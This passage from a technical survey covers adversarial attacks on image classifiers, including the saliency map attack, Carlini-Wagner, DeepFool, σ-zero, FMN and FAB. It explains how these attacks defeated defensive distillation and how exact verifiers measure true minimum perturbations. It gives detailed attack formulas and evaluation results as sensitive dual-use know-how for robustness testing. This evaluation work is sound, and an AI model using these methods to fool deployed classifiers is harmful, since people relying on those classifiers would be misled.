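Wiyatno and Xu compared the versions without a cap, counting only the easiest target for each image. On MNIST, the probability version changed 17.9 features on average and the logit version 52.0. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 15.5 and 42.2. But Carlini and Wagner found the logit version better on CIFAR-10, so neither version is reliably stronger.

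On defensively distilled networks, Wiyatno and Xu's probability version succeeded on only 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while the logit version succeeded on all of them. Carlini and Wagner had reported that both versions fail on such networks. The two pairs of researchers trained their networks separately, and neither pair explains the disagreement.

### The cost of searching every pair

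An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of features and a CIFAR-10 image about 4.7 million. The ImageNet photographs in Carlini and Wagner's tests had 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 features. Searching all their pairs takes about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations at every step. Carlini and Wagner found that scoring single features instead made the attack succeed much less often, so they recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image. These failures are not evidence that the network was robust, because they occurred only because the search required too much computation.

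A faster search could find the same pair by first discarding features that can't belong to it, which would usually leave far fewer pairs to check. A feature can't belong to the best pair if at least two others each raise the target more and lower the other classes more, because replacing it with one of them would improve the score. The probability version doesn't need to search pairs, since its best pair consists of the two best single features.

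### Weighted and Taylor versions

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-Based Saliency Maps Attacks*, addressed the problem of irrelevant classes. Their weighted version multiplies each non-target class's derivatives by that class's current probability before adding them to β. In the worked example, classes 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0.66 and 0.10, so for features 1 and 2

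β = 0.66 × (0.4 + 0.5) + 0.10 × (−0.3 − 2.5) = 0.31

This is positive, so the attack rejects the pair that the original version chose. It picks features 3 and 4 instead and reaches the target in one step, although it still changes one more feature than necessary.

The Taylor version also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, the amount by which the feature can still rise. The original attack uses the full derivative for a pixel at 0.9, even though that pixel can rise by only 0.1.

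Combey and colleagues compared the three versions on all correctly classified test images, with the same maximum number of steps for both datasets. The last column includes only successful attacks.

| Data | Version | Success rate | Average features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 87.3% | 44.6 |
| MNIST | Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 |
| MNIST | Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 84.9% | 46.1 |
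| CIFAR-10 | Weighted | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Taylor | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The original attack did about ten points worse on MNIST than in Papernot and colleagues' experiment. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their network, which had a slightly higher test accuracy of 99.49%. On a less accurate network of the same design, the original attack succeeded 96.7% of the time. The Taylor version fooled the more accurate network almost every time, but an evaluator with only the original attack might have concluded that this network was also more robust.

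The new versions were also about 1.3 to 1.4 times faster because they needed fewer steps. They still search over pairs of features, so they don't scale to large images. On small images, they are an alternative to the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, which changed fewer features in a small CIFAR-10 comparison but took at least 54 times as long.

### Following the boundary

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original and moves towards the original. It first uses binary search to find a point on the boundary between the two labels. At each later step, it uses the gradient to estimate the direction of the boundary, then finds the short move along it that most reduces the chosen distance. Brendel and colleagues expect gradients to be more reliable near the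 boundary than near the original image, where masking often makes them useless.

They tested the attack on 1,000 images per network after tuning the competing attacks extensively. The saliency map attack often failed on the defended networks, while their own attack succeeded close to 100% of the time. The table gives the median share of features changed in untargeted attacks.

| Defence | Data | Saliency map attack | Brendel and colleagues |
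|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 22.8% | 7.1% |
| Provable defence | MNIST | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Logit pairing, a form of adversarial training | Small ImageNet images | 0.65% | 0.02% |

The saliency map attack overestimated the L0 distance on every network, by a factor of at least 2 and as much as about 27. Because the factor varied, dividing the results by a constant wouldn't correct them. The provable defence was 1.8 times as robust as distillation when measured with this attack, but about eight times as robust when measured with the stronger one.

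Another result shows that the saliency map attack was missing adversarial examples. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, its median was 22.8% for untargeted attacks but 13.1% for targeted ones. Since any targeted success is also an untargeted success, a thorough untargeted search couldn't have needed more changes than a targeted one.

### σ-zero

Brendel and colleagues' attack is slow and depends on its starting point. σ-zero, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, starts from the original image and uses ordinary gradient descent. Normally this wouldn't work for L0, because the count of changed features stays constant except when a feature leaves or returns to its original value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation:

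L0(δ) ≈ the sum over all features of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged feature counts as 0, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The attack divides this approximate count by the number of features n and adds it to a loss based on the logits:

loss = max(Z_y − the highest other logit, 0) + 1 if the label is still correct

loss = 0 once the label is wrong

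Until it succeeds, the attack mainly tries to change the label. Afterwards only the count remains to be minimised. Each of its 1,000 iterations has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the approximate count, and divide it by its largest entry.
2. Move against this gradient and clip the features to their valid range. The step size starts at 1 and gradually shrinks.
3. Reset every feature whose change is smaller than a threshold τ, initially 0.3.
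4. Raise τ a little if the label is wrong, or lower it if the label is still correct.
5. Save the perturbation if it succeeds with fewer changed features than the best one so far.

The resets are essential. In an ablation study by Cinà and colleagues, versions of σ-zero that relied on the smooth count alone changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, mostly by small amounts. Resetting also lets σ-zero undo an earlier change to a feature, which the saliency map attack can't do.

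The table compares the median number of changed features on four networks, with the average time per image in brackets. Pintor, Roli and colleagues proposed the fast minimum-norm attack in 2021.

| Network | Fast minimum-norm | Brendel and colleagues | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for L-infinity | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 11 (0.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L1 | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 32 (0.4 s) |
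| ImageNet, standard training | 12 (0.7 s) | 7 (232 s) | 5 (1.2 s) |
| ImageNet, trained for L-infinity | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) | 23 (5.7 s) |

All three attacks eventually fooled every network on every image, although Brendel and colleagues' attack did so only when Cinà and colleagues supplied a misclassified starting image. With the library's default start, it often stopped early, and its success rate on the first network was 14.7%. Even a strong attack can therefore make a classifier look robust if the software can't find a starting point.

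Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that have a fixed L0 budget, and it did best in 17 of 18 configurations. σ-zero did less well in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which limited the number of changed pixels instead of changed colour values. The paper compared it with Sparse-AutoAttack, which had a larger computing budget than the attacks in Cinà and colleagues' main tests. On the RobustBench CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero and another gradient attack left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as Sparse-AutoAttack did. The paper's own attack matched Sparse-AutoAttack to within one percentage point or beat it in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half of Sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation.

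### Surviving the saliency map attack

A failed saliency map attack shows only that one greedy sequence of full-sized changes, usually all in the same direction, did not produce the target label within the cap. A different sequence might have succeeded with fewer changes. Defensive distillation is the clearest example. Its designers reported 99.06% accuracy on MNIST against changes to as many as 112 pixels, the saliency map attack's usual cap, but Brendel and colleagues' attack needed to change a median of about six pixels.

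The attack is also unreliable for ranking defences. Combey and colleagues trained three MNIST networks, each on extra adversarial images from a different version of the attack, and attacked all three. The table gives the success rates, so lower figures mean greater robustness.

| Source of extra training images | Original attack | Taylor version |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 77.9% | 85.1% |
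| Weighted version | 77.6% | 92.0% |
| Taylor version | 76.4% | 87.4% |

Under the original attack, the three networks are almost equally robust, with the last slightly ahead. Under the Taylor version, the first is the most robust and the second is seven points behind it. With only one network per row, the exact order could be due to chance. Even so, a small change to the original attack's formula would have raised its success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

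Papernot and colleagues proposed a robustness measure that has a similar weakness. It uses the share of saliency scores that are zero to estimate how hard an image is to attack, without running the attack. If gradient masking makes all of a network's gradients zero, its saliency scores are also zero, and the network receives the highest possible robustness rating.

Each successful saliency map attack still gives a valid upper bound on the minimum L0 distance, so the attack is useful for quickly rejecting a weak defence on small images. To support a claim of robustness, an evaluator should also run σ-zero and Sparse-AutoAttack and keep the smallest successful change for each image.

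## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

The saliency map attack keeps its perturbation small mainly by stopping early. Optimised attacks try to solve the minimum-norm problem itself, which is hard because of the constraint that the label must be wrong. PGD can enforce a budget with a simple projection, but there is no such projection onto the set of inputs that a deep network misclassifies. The first optimised attacks therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty.

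### L-BFGS and DeepFool

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image in L2 that a network would give a chosen wrong label t. They solved

minimise c × ‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second term falls as the network assigns t a higher probability. The attack is named after L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimiser it uses to solve the problem for different values of c. A large c keeps the image close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, so the closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still changes the label to t. The paper specifies the smallest c, which seems to be a mistake. This method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss isn't.

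On a small MNIST network, the attack caused every training image to be misclassified, using perturbations with an average L2 length of about 1.6. With random noise of length about 28, the network still classified half of the digits correctly.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, did without the penalty. Their attack treats the network as linear, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this from the new point until the label changes. If the margin there is m and its gradient is g, each jump is

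step = −m × g / ‖g‖₂²

With more than two classes, the attack computes a step for every wrong class and takes the shortest. It usually needs fewer than three steps, and it lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to ensure that it crosses the boundary.

The earlier two-feature example for iterative attacks had the margin 0.25 − 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 20δ₁δ₂. DeepFool's first jump goes to (0.1, 0.05), where the margin is still 0.1. Its second goes to (0.15, 0), where the margin is −0.05, and the attack stops with an L2 length of 0.15. The shortest successful perturbation is about (0.104, −0.039), with a length of 0.111. DeepFool overestimates the distance by about 35% because it minimises the length of each jump rather than the total distance from the original image, and stops at its first success.

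DeepFool improved on the attacks of its time. On a LeNet network for MNIST, its average perturbation was 20% as long as the image itself in L2, compared with 25% for L-BFGS and 100% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. A sign step is also poorly suited to L2. In L-infinity, the method's average perturbation was 2.6 times as large as DeepFool's, rather than five times.

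They also showed that testing a defence with a weak attack can give misleading results. After they trained a CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign examples, measuring robustness with that same attack overstated the effect of the training. It also missed an initial loss of robustness that showed up when they used DeepFool.

### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty but changed almost every other part of L-BFGS. Their L2 attack solves

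minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(the highest logit among the other classes − Zₜ, −κ)

where Zₜ is the target's logit. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target trails the leading class, and it becomes zero when the target catches up. For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the second class as the target, f is 1.0. If the attack changes the logits to 1.5, 1.6 and 0.1, f is zero and the attack has no reason to make the mistake more confident. From then on, it only shortens the perturbation.

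Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after testing seven candidates on MNIST. The same formula with softmax probabilities in place of logits reached a randomly chosen target on only 44% of images, while the logit version always succeeded. Cross-entropy, the loss in L-BFGS, also always succeeded, but with about 25% more distortion on average. Carlini and Wagner attribute these results to the softmax, which makes the gradient tiny near a confidently classified image. The average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A value of c large enough to move the image at the start is therefore far too large near the decision boundary. Logits change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, so one value of c can work throughout.

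The next change concerns the limits on each pixel. Clipping after every step can disrupt an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each altered pixel as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ × (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and let the optimiser change w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The optimiser can then move freely without ever producing an invalid image. They used Adam, which adapts its step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer.

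### Choosing the constant c

In this version c multiplies the loss, so the attack needs the smallest c that works. A locally linear network shows why. Suppose that the target trails by m and that the gradient of f has length G. Moving a distance d in the best direction adds d² to the total and removes c × G × d from it, so the total is lowest at d = cG/2, unless the attack reaches the boundary first, at d = m/G. It therefore succeeds only if

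c ≥ 2m / G²

With m = 1 and G = 2, the boundary is 0.5 away and c must be at least 0.5. At c = 0.3, the attack settles at a distance of 0.3 and fails. With a larger c, the total is still lowest at the boundary, but the first steps are driven mostly by the target label rather than by distance, and gradient descent may end up at a farther point on the boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer.

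The threshold depends on the image, so the attack runs a binary search over c for each one. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best values of c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values, as the formula implies for networks with smaller gradients.

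If a network's logits become 100 times larger, m and G also become 100 times larger, so by the formula the required c is 100 times smaller. The search finds this new c and produces the same perturbation as before.

Gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, so the attack also starts from random points no further from the original image than the best adversarial example found so far. Carlini and Wagner then round the result, because stored images allow only 256 values per pixel. If rounding makes the attack fail, they adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again, and this repair always succeeded.

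Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. The resulting perturbation is larger than the minimum, but it transfers better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and computed adversarial examples on one of them. The share of these examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at about κ = 20.

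### L0: removing the least useful pixels

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of changed pixels, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a tool for finding pixels it can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the slope of f there, which estimates how much the change helped.
3. Restore the least helpful pixel to its original value and freeze it.
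4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

Suppose one pixel changed by 0.5 where the slope has size 0.2, and another changed by 0.1 where the slope has size 4. Multiplying change by slope gives contributions of about 0.1 and 0.4, so the attack freezes the first pixel even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final L0 distances were 1.5 times as high.

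Like the saliency map attack, this attack is greedy, because it never unfreezes a pixel. It ends with a set of pixels that it could not reduce further, but this may not be the smallest set that works.

### L-infinity: a shrinking threshold

Replacing the L2 term with ‖δ‖∞ works badly, because L-infinity penalises only the largest change. Suppose two features both help to reach the target and have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces the first change, while f can still increase the second. After the next step they might be 0.48 and 0.51. The penalty then applies only to the second feature, so the following step reverses the move, and the attack can oscillate without making progress.

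Carlini and Wagner penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c × f(x + δ) + the sum over all features of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, the penalty on these two features is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, and it pushes both changes down together. The attack starts with τ = 1. Whenever it succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below τ. About 17 reductions bring τ down to 0.17. Because each reduction is 10%, the final distance can be up to about a tenth larger than a finer schedule would give.

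For both the L0 and the L-infinity attack, c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

### How much the search gained

Carlini and Wagner compared targeted attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. The table gives mean distances for randomly chosen targets. Attacks succeeded every time unless a percentage follows the distance.

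| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | Saliency map, logits | 56 | 58 | Failed |
| L0 | Saliency map, probabilities | 45 | 110 | Failed |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

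The means cover only successful attacks, which makes an attack that often fails look better than it is. The fast gradient sign method's mean of 0.26 on MNIST leaves out the 58% of images on which no step length reached the target, and these were probably the harder ones. In Carlini and Wagner's test of loss functions on the hardest targets, the probability-based loss had a mean distortion of 2.93 and the logit loss 6.03, but the probability-based loss succeeded on only 18% of images, while the logit loss succeeded on all of them. Rony and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting medians in which a failed attack counts as the distance to a uniform grey image.

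Under L0, the optimised attack changed roughly a third as many pixels as the better saliency version on MNIST, and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. Under L-infinity, its advantage over iterative gradient sign was only 16% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10 it did worse, with a mean perturbation of 0.0092 against 0.0078, although Carlini and Wagner stated that their attacks found closer adversarial examples in every case. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, all three L-infinity methods had a mean perturbation of 0.004, which is about one step on the 256-value scale and left almost no room for improvement.

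Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack only with DeepFool, which is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with their results for the easiest target. The mean perturbation was 1.36 for Carlini-Wagner and 2.11 for DeepFool on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. These gaps may be partly due to the software, since Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues used Foolbox's version on networks of the same design, and on CIFAR-10 the medians were almost equal, at 0.145 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.150 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median was lower, at 0.27 against 0.40. Carlini-Wagner's large advantage on MNIST did hold up, as DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images there.

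The asymmetry between distances also reflects how well the older attacks minimised the perturbation. Iterative gradient sign recomputes its gradient at every step, and Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which it succeeded, so in their tests it was already close to a minimum-norm attack. The saliency map attack does not revise its earlier pixel changes, and DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so optimisation had more room to improve on them.

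### Defensive distillation

The attacks' greatest effect was on a defence that had appeared to stop nearly everything. *Defensive distillation* divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) sets out the method:

1. Train a network with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
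2. Record its probabilities for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The evaluation ran the saliency map attack on 100 images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong labels and allowing it to change up to 112 features. The table gives the attack's success rate.

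| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST, the average share of features that the attack had to change also rose, from 1.55% to about 14%. But the attack stopped at 112 of the 784 features (14.29%), so the average probably reflects that limit rather than how many changes the network could withstand. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

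The theoretical argument for distillation was that a high temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities, and that the weights preserve this smoothness when the temperature returns to 1. Measured gradients seemed to support this. The average gradient of the distilled network was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

Carlini and Wagner instead attribute the tiny gradients to large logits. The network learns to make its logits about T times larger so that it can fit the training labels despite the division by T. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on their ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. Returning the temperature to 1 removes the division, so the large logits cause the saturation described earlier for the fast gradient sign method. The network hasn't become smoother around the image,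 so the nearest adversarial example can be as close as before.

The older attacks failed for related reasons:

- L-BFGS had no gradient to follow and stopped. It worked again with the logit loss, or with the logits divided by T.
- DeepFool failed because the gradients of the probabilities were zero. Its jumps don't depend on the scale of the logits, since m and g grow together, so a version that uses logits should avoid this problem.
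- The probability version of the saliency map attack and the fast gradient sign method also had zero gradients.
- The logit version of the saliency map attack had usable gradients, but larger logits magnified the weight it gives to irrelevant classes.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a standard attack needed only three minor changes to succeed against this defence, one of which was shrinking the inputs to the softmax. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

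Their three new attacks succeeded on every image. The next table compares the mean distances for random targets on ordinary and distilled networks.

| Data | Distance | Ordinary | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
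| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no robustness. This fits their MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity distances nearly doubled. That could be a real, modest benefit or a difference between two particular networks. Either way, it is much less protection than one would expect from an attack success rate of 5%. On MNIST they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relationship between temperature and mean L2 distance (correlation −0.05), although the saliency map attack's success rate again fell rapidly as the temperature rose.

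Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network with κ = 40 transferred to a distilled one every time, so attackers did not need the distilled network's gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a modified version.

### Faster attacks without the search over c

The search over c makes the Carlini-Wagner attack slow. In Rony and colleagues' tests, the attack used nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each, and computed about 54,000 gradients per MNIST image. Later attacks removed c from the optimisation problem.

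Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), changes its L2 budget ε at every step. It moves along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to length ε. If the model misclassifies the current image, ε shrinks by 5%; otherwise it grows by 5%. The attack therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the gradient improves the perturbation's direction. With 100 steps, its median distance on MNIST was 1.45, compared with 1.41 for the full Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found shorter perturbations than Carlini-Wagner. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took ten minutes, compared with 35 hours for Carlini-Wagner, though at 100 steps DDN failed on 0.4% of them.

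The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends this idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. It treats ε as an upper limit, because rescaling every perturbation to exactly ε hinders the search in norms other than L2. Until it first succeeds, it uses the linear distance formula, setting ε to the current distance plus the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm. Afterwards it raises or lowers ε by a percentage that shrinks over time, which damps the oscillation. Under L0, it keeps only the ε largest changes. FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, starts with no limit on the perturbation's size so that the search is unrestricted in its first steps.

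The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, corrects the two faults that made DeepFool's perturbations too long. At each step it projects both the current image and the original onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Once the label is wrong, it goes 10% of the way back towards the original and continues searching. In the two-feature example, DeepFool's second jump ended at (0.15, 0). If the original's projection has a weight of 0.1 and we ignore a small extrapolation, FAB would instead go to (0.1425, −0.0075) and then back to a distance of 0.128, where the label is still wrong, before taking further steps.

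*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* reports median L2 distances for untargeted attacks after about 1,000 queries, meaning evaluations of the network. The brackets show how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final result.

| Attack | MNIST, standard training | CIFAR-10, trained for L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.49 (110) | 0.67 (67) |
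| DDN | 1.46 (12) | 0.64 (13) |
| FMN | 1.41 (16) | 0.61 (28) |
| FAB | 1.45 (14) | 0.66 (18) |

The distances differ by no more than 10%, while the number of queries falls by a factor of two to nine. These figures come from the best of several settings for each image, so a complete evaluation takes more queries than the numbers in brackets. FAB's queries are also slower because it computes gradients for every class. On the CIFAR-10 network, each took about three times as long as one of Carlini-Wagner's, which cancels most of FAB's advantage there. The methods don't agree this closely on every network. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner distance was more than three times FMN's.

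FAB's steps, like DeepFool's on logits, don't depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein showed the benefit on a CIFAR-10 defence with the same weakness as distillation. At 8/255 in L-infinity, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced it to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a better step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

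Their wider comparison averaged robust accuracy over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five budgets, with 100 restarts each for PGD and the minimum-norm attack FAB. The averages were almost equal under L-infinity, at 46.1% for PGD and 45.5% for FAB, but under L2 PGD averaged 44.9% and FAB 35.6%. Much of the L2 gap probably comes from an MNIST network trained for L-infinity that masks its gradients, since PGD fell as much as 65 points behind the best attack in a single case. On a subset of ImageNet, with ten restarts each, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB even under L2, at 31.8% against 33.2%.

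## How close attacks come to the true minimum

An optimised attack tries to find the smallest adversarial perturbation, but its result may be larger than the true minimum, with no indication of how much larger. Researchers have measured this gap by computing exact minima on very small networks and, on larger ones, by comparing each attack's result with the best result from many attacks.

### Exact minima on a small network

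*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack with the true minimum distances. It used Reluplex, a program that verifies networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Given an image, a target label and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so once the program fixes the side for every unit, the whole network is linear and the search becomes a linear programming problem. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

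A binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a minimum distance:

1. Run the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its distance is the upper limit, and the lower limit is zero.
2. Ask Reluplex whether an adversarial example exists within the midpoint of the two limits.
3. If it finds one, reduce the upper limit. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower limit to the midpoint.
4. Repeat until the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

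From a starting distance of 0.063, this takes about six queries.

Carlini and colleagues tested a small MNIST classifier with 97% accuracy, about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and a version of it with PGD adversarial training. They measured distance in L-infinity and L1, so the study gives no exact minima for L0 or L2. For each network and distance, they targeted all nine wrong labels on ten images, making 90 attacks. The table covers only the searches that finished before a time limit.

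| Network | Distance | Searches finished | Carlini-Wagner mean | Exact mean | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the improvement on each attack separately, so it doesn't match the ratio of the two means. Six finished searches are too few to support the figure of 34.9%. The finished searches on the standard network were also not typical. Under L-infinity, their Carlini-Wagner distances averaged 0.042, compared with about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished searches, whose gap to the true minimum is unknown.

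Individual gaps could be much larger than the averages. In many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best iterative result, and a 40% gap means the attack overestimated the distance by two-thirds. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact minimum under L-infinity was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target.

Carlini and colleagues traced these gaps to local minima. When they moved the original image slightly towards the exact solution, gradient descent found it. Random moves made little difference, so random restarts would probably not have closed the gaps. Large gaps tended to occur on the same images, because the gradient on those images initially led away from the best solution for most targets. Trying every target is therefore not a reliable remedy either.

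These errors did not affect the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 L-infinity attacks for which both searches finished, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The Carlini-Wagner distances rose by a factor of 4.3. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the exact distance, by an average of 12.8%.

### A larger test with several attacks

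Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, found smaller gaps when they combined attacks. They ran six attacks and random noise on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the smallest L-infinity perturbation for each image, and compared it with the minimum from an exact solver. The kept perturbations exceeded the minimum by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. With faster attack settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, the averages were 4.7% and 2.0%.

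This test was easier than Carlini and colleagues' because the attacks were untargeted and one could succeed where another failed. The averages also leave out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver could not establish a minimum. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks exceeded 56% accuracy on clean images.

The errors were also predictable. On average, a straight line relating the attack distances to the exact minimum distances explained more than 99% of the variation, so an evaluator could correct for the overestimate on networks like these. But fitting the line requires exact minima, which are not available for the networks used in most evaluations.

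### Why exact search does not scale

A network with 50 undecided ReLUs has up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of cases. Verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one, but Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L-infinity distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every known exact method therefore needs exponential time in the worst case. Their experiments used about 45,000 processor-core hours. L1 is harder still for Reluplex because it needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to compute absolute values, using |δᵢ| = ReLU(2δᵢ) − δᵢ.

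Newer verifiers start with a calculation that takes less computation, bounding how far the logits can move within the perturbation budget. They stop if the bounds show that the correct class must keep the highest logit. Otherwise, they split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

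Verifiers now attempt the competition's tests but do not always solve them. The tests include CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per image, and an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, on which some tests change only one pixel. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with one of the bounding methods, which probably makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks. The vision transformers, a more complex type of network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their L-infinity budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Each test covers a single budget, so finding a minimum takes several tests.

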